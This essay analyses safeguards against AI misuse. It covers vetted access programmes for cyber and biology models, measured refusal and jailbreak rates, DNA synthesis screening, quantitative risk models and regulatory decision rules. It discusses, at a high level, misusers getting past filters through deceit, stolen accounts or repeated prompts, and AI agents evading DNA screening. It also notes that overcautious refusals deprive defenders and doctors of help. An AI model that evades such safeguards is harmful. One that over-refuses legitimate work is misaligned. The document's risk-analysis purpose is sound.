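OpenAI's version, Daybreak, has two tiers, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue removes the separate cybersecurity filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, to people who have permission to test systems by attacking them. OpenAI is more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version reviews and patches code but refuses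 to create a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers will get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, with access through Daybreak Blue afterwards.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is the same model with more permissive safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Three programmes lead to Mythos or to looser versions of its other models:

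| Programme | What it opens | Who can join | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General models without the separate cyber filters | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work | None in the August announcement |
| Daybreak Red | Specially trained cyber models | Teams authorised to do advanced vulnerability research or attack testing | None in the August announcement |
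| Astra's advanced cyber features | The strongest cyber abilities | Chosen testers at first | "Small group" |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos models | Organisations that protect critical software and infrastructure | About 200 organisations by June |
| Cyber Verification Program | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models, later Mythos too | Security teams that apply | None in the announcements |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos with safeguards fitted to professional research | Life scientists who apply | First participants enrolled by September |

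Glasswing's original group numbered about 50, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In April, OpenAI described plans to scale up an earlier programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), but the August announcement doesn't say how many people got in.

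Approved users must do extra work and give up some privacy for access. OpenAI checks their identities, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and has them sign legal attestations. Since September it has also required hardware security keys on individual accounts. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, though under *Claude Mythos 5.2* some security customers are still covered by an earlier promise of no retention.

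People outside the programmes lose more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the worry that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, in an industry where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. Access also depends on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could have it, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over the rest. Biologists waited longest, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that most of them would be limited to the weaker Opus models for now.

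Some test scores indicate how much the restrictions reduce usefulness. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on a test of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, scored 60.9 percent. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the second gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened, but it had earlier reported a standard error of about 4 points for each model on that test, so the 0.7-point gap could be noise.

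OpenAI's figures show what the vetting protects. It measured how often each version completes requests for advanced and potentially dangerous cyber work:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the separate filters from Sol raises completion by only half a point, so the model's trained refusals alone stopped nearly as many of these requests as the refusals and filters together. The two overlap, as described in the section on why effects do not add up. The access check for Daybreak Red therefore matters much more than the one for Daybreak Blue, at least for this kind of request. These requests were plain, however, and someone trying to trick the model might get past its trained refusals and be stopped by the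 filter. In OpenAI's tests on a set of jailbreaks it chose, Sol refused 59 percent and Astra refused 91.5 percent, which cuts failures from 41 to 8.5 percent.

Neither company's announcements include how many applicants it turned away, how many of those were honest, or how many approved users it caught misusing a model. Estimating an access control's failure probability and lost usefulness would require these numbers.

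### A vetted programme adds a route

In the invented example, a misuser of the developer's system has to get past both the access control and the filter. In Daybreak and the Mythos programmes, however, a person who passes the vetting gets a looser filter, or none. The fault tree for such a programme needs an additional route to the developer's help, with the vetting as its main safeguard.

Let v be the chance that a misuser gets help by that route, whether through deceit, through a stolen account or as an approved user who turns to misuse. If the looser filter stops nothing, the invented example becomes

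Harm's probability = 0.0157 + 0.184 × v

At v = 0.02 the harm's probability is 0.0194, and the programme cancels the benefit of the access control upgrade. This value of v means that one misuser in fifty gets through, which is a low rate for any identity check. Misusers who dislike giving their names may never apply, which keeps v down, but determined misusers may apply anyway.

But the programme also lets the developer run a stricter filter for the public with less lost usefulness, because professionals can get access through the programme instead. Anthropic relied on this when it released Fable 5. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of these cyber abilities, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable's filters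 were strong but imprecise, so the vetted programmes had to make up for the imprecision.

In cybersecurity the vetted users also strengthen the external bottleneck. An attacker needs a weakness in somebody's software, and defenders with a strong model can find and close it first. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed the problem. Suppose S in the example is the chance that the target's defences fail, and a programme lets 1 misuser in 100 through. The programme breaks even if the defenders' work lowers S from 0.20 to 0.179. If the chance of outside help is already 0.5, a drop to 0.198 is enough, because the programme then gives misusers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The researchers' open letter makes good sense in the second case but is much weaker in the first.

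Most harms in biology can't be fixed the way a software flaw can be patched. A vetted biologist may help to develop a vaccine, but that takes longer than patching a browser and doesn't make the next attempt fail. The case for wide access is therefore weaker in biology on risk alone, and rests on the value of the research.

Anthropic also gives defenders part of the benefit without direct access to the model, through a scanning tool that runs Mythos 5 in the background. Partners are building the tool into their own products. The user receives a patch or a security alert and can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic says the risk is much lower than with direct access, which is plausible, but it gives no figure. Some of the protection depends on customers scanning only code they own.

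### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes the usual check, in which the supplier compares each order with a database of sequences of concern. The check applies to anyone who orders DNA this way, whichever AI system helped them, if any, but not to a misuser whose plan avoids ordering it.

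The practice entered US policy through a 2024 framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The framework is not an act of Congress, and later officials can change it. The government can use it to steer what it funds and buys, but it can't by itself oblige every supplier in the world to screen. A developer should therefore treat screening coverage as uncertain, even where its own country has a policy.

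Coverage and accuracy combine in one formula. Let u be the chance that the misuser finds a supplier that doesn't screen, and m the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier misses. Then

Failure probability = u + (1 − u) × m

Suppose the share of misusers who find a supplier that doesn't screen (u) and the miss rate of screening (m) are both 0.10 (invented numbers). The failure probability is then 0.19. Halving the miss rate lowers it to 0.145, a reduction similar to that of the upgrade from 0.20 to 0.15 in the running example. But misusers don't choose suppliers at random. If half of them find one that doesn't screen, the failure probability is 0.55, and halving the miss rate lowers it only to 0.525. Halving the number who find such a supplier lowers it to 0.325. A developer could pay for better screening software, but closing the gaps in coverage takes the other suppliers' consent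 or a law, so a developer may be unable to buy the more valuable upgrade.

In 2025 a team led by Wittmann showed that existing screening tools missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, then worked with four synthesis companies to develop and install improvements. This suggests that a developer could get this part of the upgrade fairly quickly by paying for tests and sharing the results. It also suggests that S depends on the help the misuser already has. Ali and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AI agents did better than the median expert on tasks that included getting past the screening. The fault tree treats S as independent of where the help came from. The right value for S is the failure rate against someone with AI help, which may be higher than the rate against ordinary orders.

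BioFirewall checks planned edits to the human genome, at a point between the AI system and the supplier. In a test on harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences, a classifier caught 72 percent of them and flagged about 1.1 percent of benign sequences. The confidence interval for the 72 percent runs from 43 to 89 percent, so the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.57. The released software doesn't yet use this classifier. If supplier screening in the running example were equally uncertain, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.0086 to 0.0447.

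The same study has a useful warning about false blocks. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans count as 288 independent tests, the true rate of refusal is below 1.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the researchers made all of them from three templates. If only the templates are independent, the limit is 63.2 percent:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with n = 288 or n = 3. Any safeguard tested on many variants of a few cases has this problem, and filters are no exception.

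Cost is the least certain number for supplier screening in the example. The 5 units are invented, and only suppliers could replace them with a real figure, by adding up the costs of software, staff time on flagged orders, and delayed or lost sales.

### Where real inputs come from

A fault tree with guessed numbers is still a guess. Some of the most detailed attempts to do better for AI misuse are two linked reports of December 2025, both led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model has four factors:

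Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. The method uses an OR gate, as a fault tree does, where an attacker can try several alternatives. It uses another gate where the attacker must commit to one route, a case that needed separate treatment in the section on substitutes and complements.

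The teams first estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using incident reports, historical frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To check the reviewing, they secretly falsified three of one expert's twelve probabilities, and he objected to all three. To estimate what AI adds, they then rank the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by difficulty. They ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. For each of about five difficulty levels, the experts give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, then discuss and revise their answers. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution for the yearly harm.

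A single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Nine cybersecurity experts did the full exercise for one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate the experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the real experts, but often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

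In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time raised the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for the rise across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and say they published them so that experts can see where they disagree.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Net benefit depends on two of these quantities, the number of attempts and the harm each success does. Risk reduction per unit of cost uses neither, so a ranking based on it is more reliable.

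### Ranking mitigations by bottleneck

The models also guide the choice of defences. Murray and colleagues recommend finding the bottleneck steps of an attack and putting defensive resources there. The cyber report finds that AI helps attackers most in three of the fourteen stages it considers: getting in, running malicious code and doing the damage. However, how much it helps varies a lot within each stage.

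A hypothetical attack has three steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.072. Raising the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles that, while raising the easiest from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 11 percent. AI help would therefore do the most harm at the hardest step, the bottleneck. But halving any of the three probabilities halves the attack's chance of success, so a defender who can halve one of them should pick whichever is cheapest to halve. Like Birnbaum importance, a bottleneck ranking puts the hardest step first and leaves out cost.

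The risk models also leave out the safeguards on the AI system. The experts assume that the attacker has full access to the AI model, so they estimate the risk when every filter and access control has failed. This is probably because the risk models are meant to convert a benchmark score into a level of risk that stays valid for any AI model with that score. Filters differ between companies and can change within weeks, so estimates that included their failure rates would quickly go out of date. The method accounts for safeguards later, when someone sets a limit on risk, works out how much mitigation the limit requires and compares that with how well the existing safeguards perform.

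When the experts estimate each step's chance of success, they consider which defences outside the AI system still work at that step. The models can therefore be used to weigh the benefit of an external bottleneck against its cost, if somebody supplies the cost, but not to estimate the value of a better filter.

A simple formula can join the two halves. Let R₀ be the yearly harm without AI, R₁ the yearly harm if every attacker had full access, and g the chance that an attacker gets the help. If attackers who are refused go ahead without it, then

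Expected harm = R₀ + g × (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose R₀ is 100 and R₁ is 160 in units of money, and g is 0.0785, as in the running example. The expected harm is then 104.7. A perfect filter would lower it by only 1.7, because most of the remaining help comes from the outside model. A defence that cut every attack's chance of success by a quarter would lower it by 26, because it also works against attackers who never use AI. This comparison slightly favours external defences, since such a defence would be very expensive. In fields where few people can do the harm without AI, R₀ is close to zero and the gap between the two is much smaller.

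The formula also assumes that a refusal doesn't discourage anyone. Some misusers will give up when a filter stops them, and the formula leaves out this benefit of the filter. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own models, which keep the number of attackers fixed when the chance of success changes.

### Measured, estimated and missing

| | Measured | Estimated by experts | Missing |
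|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Share of test attacks stopped, harmless requests refused, computing cost | Harm an attacker could do with full access | How often real misusers get past, and where they go when they don't |
| Access control | What vetted versions complete that public ones refuse | Much the same as for filters | Misusers approved, accounts stolen, honest applicants refused or put off |
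| External bottleneck | Detection by some screening software, on small or artificial tests | Success at each step of a cyber attack against present defences | Price, real coverage, and failure rates against misusers with AI help |
| Outside model | Isolated comparisons, such as the one vulnerability | Risk at a given level of ability | The chance that a misuser gets the same help |

Tests of a filter usually measure how often it misses a single prompt, but a determined misuser sends more than one. If a filter misses 1 percent of prompts, independently each time, someone who tries 20 times has an 18 percent chance of getting through. A fault tree that counts whole misuse attempts rather than single prompts should use the 18 percent figure as the filter's failure probability.

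Some of the missing numbers would be cheap to collect. A developer can test its vetting as it tests its filter, by having auditors apply with false credentials and counting the approvals. If all 149 such applications are rejected, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 50 get through. At 1 in 50, the vetted route cancelled out the benefit of the access control upgrade. The auditors would have to invent 149 distinct applicants, because the developer would learn little more from small variations on three stories than from three applications.

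## Decision rules for a developer and for a regulator

A risk model can list the cost and remaining risk of each portfolio, but a developer or regulator still has to choose one. They mostly use four rules, each of which requires a number that the model can't supply.

| Rule | Number from outside the model | Choice in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Least risk within a fixed budget | The budget | With 5 units: filter and access control |
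| Least cost for a fixed risk target | The highest acceptable probability of harm | For 0.010: access control and supplier screening |
| Greatest net benefit | V, the value of avoiding the harm | With V at 2,000: filter and supplier screening |
| Reduce risk until further cost is grossly disproportionate | V, and how far cost may exceed benefit | With V at 1,000 and a factor of 3: filter and supplier screening |

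### A fixed budget or a fixed target

Minimising risk within a budget leads to the efficient portfolios described earlier. The rule assumes that the budget is settled and that leftover money has no better use. But the size of the budget often matters more than how the developer divides it. Under this rule, a developer with 3 units buys the filter upgrade however severe the harm would be. The rule is still useful to the many people who choose safeguards but don't set their own budgets. They can show whoever sets the budget that raising it from 3 units to 8 would cut the harm's probability by a quarter.

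Minimising the cost of meeting a risk limit assumes that the people at risk are entitled to a certain level of protection, and that protection beyond it has no value. Small changes in the limit can then have large effects on spending. In the invented example, meeting a limit of 0.0084 costs 8 units and meeting a limit of 0.0083 costs 10. Under this rule, a developer already below the limit has no reason to buy even a very cheap improvement.

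The main argument for a target is that a regulator can check it without knowing the developer's costs, which the developer has a reason to overstate. A target also protects people who bear the risk but get nothing from the AI system. A regulator can reduce the problem of small improvements by using the target as a minimum and applying a different rule to anything beyond it.

### Greatest net benefit

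Net benefit, introduced in the section on ratios, is V times the fall in the harm's probability, minus the cost. With 1,000 misuse attempts a year and a loss of 2 units per success, V is 2,000. The best portfolio in the invented example depends on V:

| V | Best portfolio | Cost | Harm's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 526 | Nothing | 0 | 0.0157 |
| 526 to 1,316 | Access control | 2 | 0.0119 |
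| 1,316 to 1,795 | Filter | 3 | 0.01114 |
| 1,795 to 3,509 | Filter and supplier screening | 8 | 0.008355 |
| Above 3,509 | All three | 10 | 0.007785 |

Each threshold is the extra cost of the next portfolio divided by the extra risk it removes. Adding supplier screening to the filter costs 5 units and lowers the probability by 0.002785, so the threshold is 5 / 0.002785, or about 1,795.

Two efficient portfolios, filter plus access control and access control plus supplier screening, do not appear in this table because no value of V makes either the best choice when the budget is not fixed. Each is still the best purchase at certain budgets.

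The rule assumes that someone can estimate V and that a gain to one person can offset a loss to another. A rough estimate of V can be enough, because the developer only needs to know which row V falls in. Any value from 1,795 to 3,509 leads to the same purchase.

The second assumption is more troubling because net benefit allows convenience for millions of users to outweigh serious harm to a few people who never used the system. A limit applied before the net benefit calculation would protect those people, as would compensation if they survive to receive it. But ignoring cost also hurts people, such as doctors and patients whose medical questions the system refuses.

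### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this test an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The wording comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the safety regulator's view that a pipeline operators' association circulated, puts it as a formula. An employer may decline a measure if

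Cost / benefit > disproportion factor

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for the factor and judges case by case. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE doesn't let employers base a decision on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to justify falling below established good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that good practice settles the great majority of cases, and that formal analysis is for high hazards and complex or novel situations. AI safeguards are novel and have little established practice, so the analysis would matter more there than in most workplaces, although its inputs are weaker.

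ALARP with a fixed factor gives the same result as net benefit with V multiplied by that factor. If V is 1,000 in the invented example, net benefit selects access control. ALARP selects the filter and supplier screening with a factor of 2 or 3, and all three upgrades with a factor of 10.

This works only if the developer compares whole portfolios. If it considers one upgrade at a time, with a factor of 3, the result depends on the order. The developer may leave out access control if it comes last, because by then it costs 3.5 times its benefit. In any other order, the developer has to buy all three upgrades. An inspector should therefore also ask whether the developer could drop any upgrade it has already accepted.

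Gross disproportion assumes that whoever creates a risk owes it to the people exposed to spend more on safety than the benefit alone would justify. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* sets out the conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety improvement only if its cost is no greater than its benefit, because money spent beyond that point could do more good elsewhere. One reply is that a factor above 1 corrects for bias, since estimates of harm leave things out and the employer who estimates the cost also has to pay it. That is a fair reason for a factor, but an analyst who has already raised V to cover the omissions shouldn't use the factor to correct for them again.

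The test is also under legal and political pressure. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 act employers must now follow. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define tolerable risk, so that regulators apply ALARP proportionately. The government has accepted all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

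### Weighing nuclear safety upgrades in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a minimum level of protection and applies a cost test to requirements that go beyond it. Its backfit rule (eCFR, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*) covers new requirements for plants that already have a permit or licence. The commission can normally impose such a requirement only if it would substantially increase the protection of the public and that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

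The cost test doesn't apply when a plant needs the change to comply with its licence or existing rules, when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or when the commission is deciding what counts as adequate. The commission must require any change that is necessary for adequate protection. If several changes would each provide adequate protection, the operator can usually choose, but if the commission has to choose, it may consider cost.

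The backfit rule therefore works like least cost for a fixed target up to adequate protection, and like net benefit above it. It also requires a "substantial" increase in protection, which net benefit doesn't. In the invented example with V at 10,000, adding access control to the other two upgrades costs 2 units and is worth 5.7, but it lowers the remaining risk by only 7 percent, so a commission might refuse to require it.

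The courts set the boundary between the two parts. Judge Mikva writes in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that the same appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it let the commission consider costs when setting the standard of adequate protection. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't allow that. According to the NRC guidelines on backfitting, the commission issued a clearer rule in 1988, which survived in court.

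To compare safety with cost, the commission puts a price on radiation dose. The unit is the person-rem, a total dose of one rem across any number of people. According to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis*, the current value is 7,300 dollars per person-rem in 2025 dollars, which comes from multiplying two numbers:

12.6 million dollars per statistical life × 0.00058 cancer deaths per person-rem ≈ 7,300 dollars

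A statistical life is a way of adding up small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay 100 dollars to lower their own chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to avoid one expected death. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

The commission also publishes a low value of 4,300 dollars per person-rem and a high value of 10,700 to test how much a decision depends on the price. Suppose an upgrade costs 6 million dollars and would avert 1,000 person-rem over the plant's remaining life (invented figures, without discounting). The upgrade passes at the central value, where the benefit is worth 7.3 million, and at the high value, where it is worth 10.7 million, but fails at the low value, where it is worth 4.3 million. Other agencies use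 other values for a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) gives the US health department's central figure as 13.6 million in 2024 dollars, which would make a person-rem worth about 7,900 dollars.

In 1975 the NRC had studies that valued a person-rem at anywhere from $10 to $980. It found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim price. It raised the price to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200, in 2014 dollars, in a February 2022 report. The report also notes that one regulation, on reactors' radioactive waste systems, still required the 1975 figure. A regulator that sets a price for AI harms should therefore keep the number out of the text of the rule, where it is hard to update.

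The cost test may soon matter more. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to abolish the American standard of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators could ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the legal limit. At or above that level, they could use a cost-benefit analysis based on the price of a person-rem to decide whether further protection is worthwhile. Operators had complained that "reasonable" was subjective and led to requirements that the safety case didn't justify.

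Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the commission's analysis of the proposal counts higher exposure of workers and the public as a benefit, and never calculates it. If that reading is fair, the analysis treats a cost as a benefit. The benefit is the savings to operators, and the extra person-rem are a cost that the commission already knows how to price.

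### When the developer bears only part of the harm

A developer weighs the cost of safeguards against its own losses from harm, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while victims bear the rest. Suppose V is 2,000 for society as a whole and the developer bears 30 percent of the harm. The developer then acts as if V were 600 and buys only access control, although society would be best off with the filter and supplier screening. The harm is 42 percent more likely as a result (a probability of 0.0119 instead of 0.008355), and society's net benefit is 5.6 units instead of 6.69.

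The developer may also ignore some costs. If it counted its own spending but not the usefulness that users lose, the filter would cost 1, access control 1.5 and supplier screening 5. At a V of 600 it would then buy only the filter, which is worth 6.12 to society, more than access control is. Here the two omissions partly cancel out, but with other numbers they could make each other worse.

Liability is the most direct remedy because it makes the developer pay for harm to others. But the developer here buys only access control until it bears about 66 percent of the harm, and it buys supplier screening only above 90 percent. A law that doubled the developer's share from 30 to 60 percent would compensate more victims but would not change which safeguards it buys.

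If the developer pays for only 30 percent of the harm it causes because victims can prove their case only three times in ten, courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by about 3.3. Higher damages don't help if the developer pays only 30 percent because the harm exceeds everything it owns. In that case, compulsory insurance can help up to the limit of what insurers will cover, provided the premium depends on the developer's safeguards.

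Mandates don't depend on the developer's wealth. A regulator could require the filter and supplier screening, but it would have to know V and the costs. At a V of 2,000, requiring all three upgrades would be slightly too strict, but the net benefit of 5.83 would still be better than that of the developer's own choice. If V were really 1,000, requiring the filter and supplier screening would be worse than requiring nothing, because the two upgrades cost 8 units and bring a benefit of about 7.3.

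Shared funding suits supplier screening best, because the developer doesn't control it and others benefit from it. Moving from access control alone to the filter and supplier screening costs 6 more units but is worth only 2.1 to the developer, so the developer would need a subsidy of about 3.9 units. The people who bear the other 70 percent of the harm gain about 5 units from the change, so they could pay the subsidy, for example through taxes, and still gain about 1 unit.

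Developers could also share the cost of a safeguard. Once a developer has access control, better supplier screening is worth about 1.8 units to it. If three identical developers face separate misusers and one improvement in screening protects against all the misusers, it is worth about 5.4 to the group, more than the 5 it costs. Each developer would still prefer the other two to pay, so the arrangement probably needs a levy or a binding agreement.

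### The 37 percent result

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known answer in 2002 to the question of how much a firm should spend on security in total. A firm faces a possible breach with probability v and loss L, so its expected loss is v × L. Spending z lowers the probability to S, and the firm picks the z that maximises

(v − S) × L − z

The result is easiest to derive with the cost curve from the section on reliability allocation, where each e-fold cut in a probability costs the same amount k. The firm should keep spending until the last unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss, which happens at

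z = k × ln(vL / k)

Dividing both sides by the expected loss and writing x for vL / k gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss, ln(x) / x. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when x is e (about 2.72) and the firm buys exactly one e-fold. If the expected loss is 20 times the price of an e-fold, the best spending is 15 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent ceiling for two broad families of cost curve, including this one.

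The ceiling assumes that the firm bears the whole loss, cares only about average outcomes, and gets smoothly diminishing returns from the first unit spent. A safeguard that can't be bought in parts can justify spending above the ceiling. If a single upgrade costs 90 and removes an expected loss of 100, it is worth buying even though it costs 90 percent of that loss.

The model also takes the firm's exposure as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, drops that assumption for firms that deploy AI. In his model a firm chooses both how widely to deploy and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and also more damaging, and the damage grows with the AI's capability if the firm gives more capable systems broader access. With θ for capability, λ for the severity of losses and μ for how ready the organisation is, solving the model gives

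Best deployment = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as λθ is at least 1 and the result is positive. If λ and μ are both 4, raising capability from 1 to 2.25 cuts the best deployment from 2 to 1.25. Better AI can therefore be a reason to deploy less, until capability exceeds the severity of losses or the firm restricts what the system can reach. It is a theoretical model, and Choi doesn't claim that access always grows with capability.

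Choi also finds that when breaches hurt outsiders, society would want less deployment under a wider range of conditions. So a developer that ignores harm to others spends too little on safeguards and releases the system too widely for the safeguards it has.

When a failure also harms others, the 37 percent ceiling applies to everyone's expected loss, not just the developer's. In the invented example with V at 2,000, the expected loss before any upgrade is 31.4 units, so the ceiling is about 11.6, and the best portfolio costs 8. A developer that bears 30 percent of the loss and applies the rule only to its own share gets a ceiling of about 3.5 and would reject that portfolio as excessive. The correct ceiling is about 123 percent of the developer's own expected loss.

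### A risk check that value can't offset

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework in which a company may expand an AI system only if it passes two separate tests, one for risk and one for value. High value can't make up for a failed risk test.

Where company policy requires it, the risk test includes a limit on expected yearly loss. In Srivastava's invented case, an AI system would handle 1,644 refunds a day. One percent would be unsafe, at 200 dollars each, for an expected loss of about 1.2 million dollars a year. The company's limit is 300,000, so its controls must stop

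1 − 300,000 / 1,200,120 = 75 percent

of the unsafe refunds. Staff who review a sample of 600 a day and catch 85 percent of the bad ones they see would stop only 31 percent. During a pilot with 300 refunds a day, the loss without any controls would be 219,000 dollars, so the pilot would pass and reveal nothing about whether the controls suit the larger scale.

The control design with the highest net value combines automated checks with referral to staff. It is worth about 2.01 million dollars a year, but it fails because its expected loss of 333,033 is 11 percent over the limit. Cutting the volume to 1,400 refunds a day brings the loss within the limit, at 283,605, but reduces the value to 1.71 million.

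Not counting the refund losses themselves, the limit makes the company give up about 348,000 dollars of value to avoid about 49,000 dollars of expected loss, or about 7 dollars for every dollar. In ALARP terms, that is a disproportion factor of 7, which is within the range that British nuclear inspectors have used. It seems hard to justify here, because the losses are the company's own money and its net value already counts them. When the losses fall on outsiders, the limit can account for harm that the company's net value leaves out.

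A defender of the limit could add that it gives the company a reason to improve its automated checks, because the design would pass without a reduction in volume if the checks caught a little over 88 percent of unsafe refunds. The conclusion also depends on the loss per refund. The same design passes if that loss is 100 dollars instead of 200.

The framework's rule about evidence is at least as useful as its rule about value. It credits a control only with what live tests at the proposed scale support, using the lower end of the confidence range. If there are too few tests, the result is "insufficient", and the company may extend the pilot but not expand. Srivastava calculates that 59 planted attempts with none missed are enough to claim 95 percent containment with 95 percent confidence. All the cases are synthetic, and he describes the thresholds as prototype policy that still needs field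 testing. A developer using the framework for AI misuse would have to choose a limit on expected harm to the public, and the framework doesn't help with that choice.

### What current rules and company frameworks require

None of the main AI rules requires a developer to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. They are closer to a rule of meeting a fixed target at the lowest cost, except that the developer largely sets the target.

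The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define in advance which levels of severe risk they would accept, add a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The code also calls for mitigation in proportion to the risk, but it gives no formula for deciding when an upgrade is too expensive for the benefit it brings.

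California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. It makes developers disclose more, but fines can reach only a million dollars per violation, so it does little to close the gap between developers' losses and society's.

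The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. It doesn't mention a budget or a price. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewrite that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment for cases where the company has no significant lead over its competitors.

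Both clauses let cost affect safeguard decisions indirectly, through competition. They fit the earlier finding that filters and access controls achieve less when O, the chance of help from an outside model, is high. But each developer's model is an outside model to the others, so when one developer relaxes its safeguards, O rises for the rest, which gives them a reason to relax theirs too. California's law is stricter on this point. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

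### Whether catastrophic harm may have a price

Some people reject net benefit altogether for the worst harms. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No amount of money could compensate for a catastrophe such as thousands of deaths.
2. If no amount could compensate for a harm, the harm has no finite price.
3. Net benefit needs a finite price.
4. So developers must not weigh catastrophic harm against the cost of preventing it.

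The first premise is hard to dispute, since dead people can't receive compensation. The second doesn't follow from it. People who would refuse any sum to die tomorrow still drive to work, accepting a small chance of death for a modest gain. Choosing between safeguards also involves small changes in probability. Putting a price on those changes, as the EPA does with its value of a statistical life, doesn't amount to offering money for deaths.

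The third premise is true, but it affects only two of the four rules. A developer can minimise risk within a budget, or meet a target at least cost, without setting a price on harm. The usual reply is that any finite budget implies a price anyway. Suppose the developer in the invented example buys the filter and supplier screening and nothing else. It paid 5 units for the last step but declined to pay 2 more for access control, so it acted as if V were between 1,795 and 3,509. With 1,000 attempts a year, that is between 1.8 and 3.5 units per harm.

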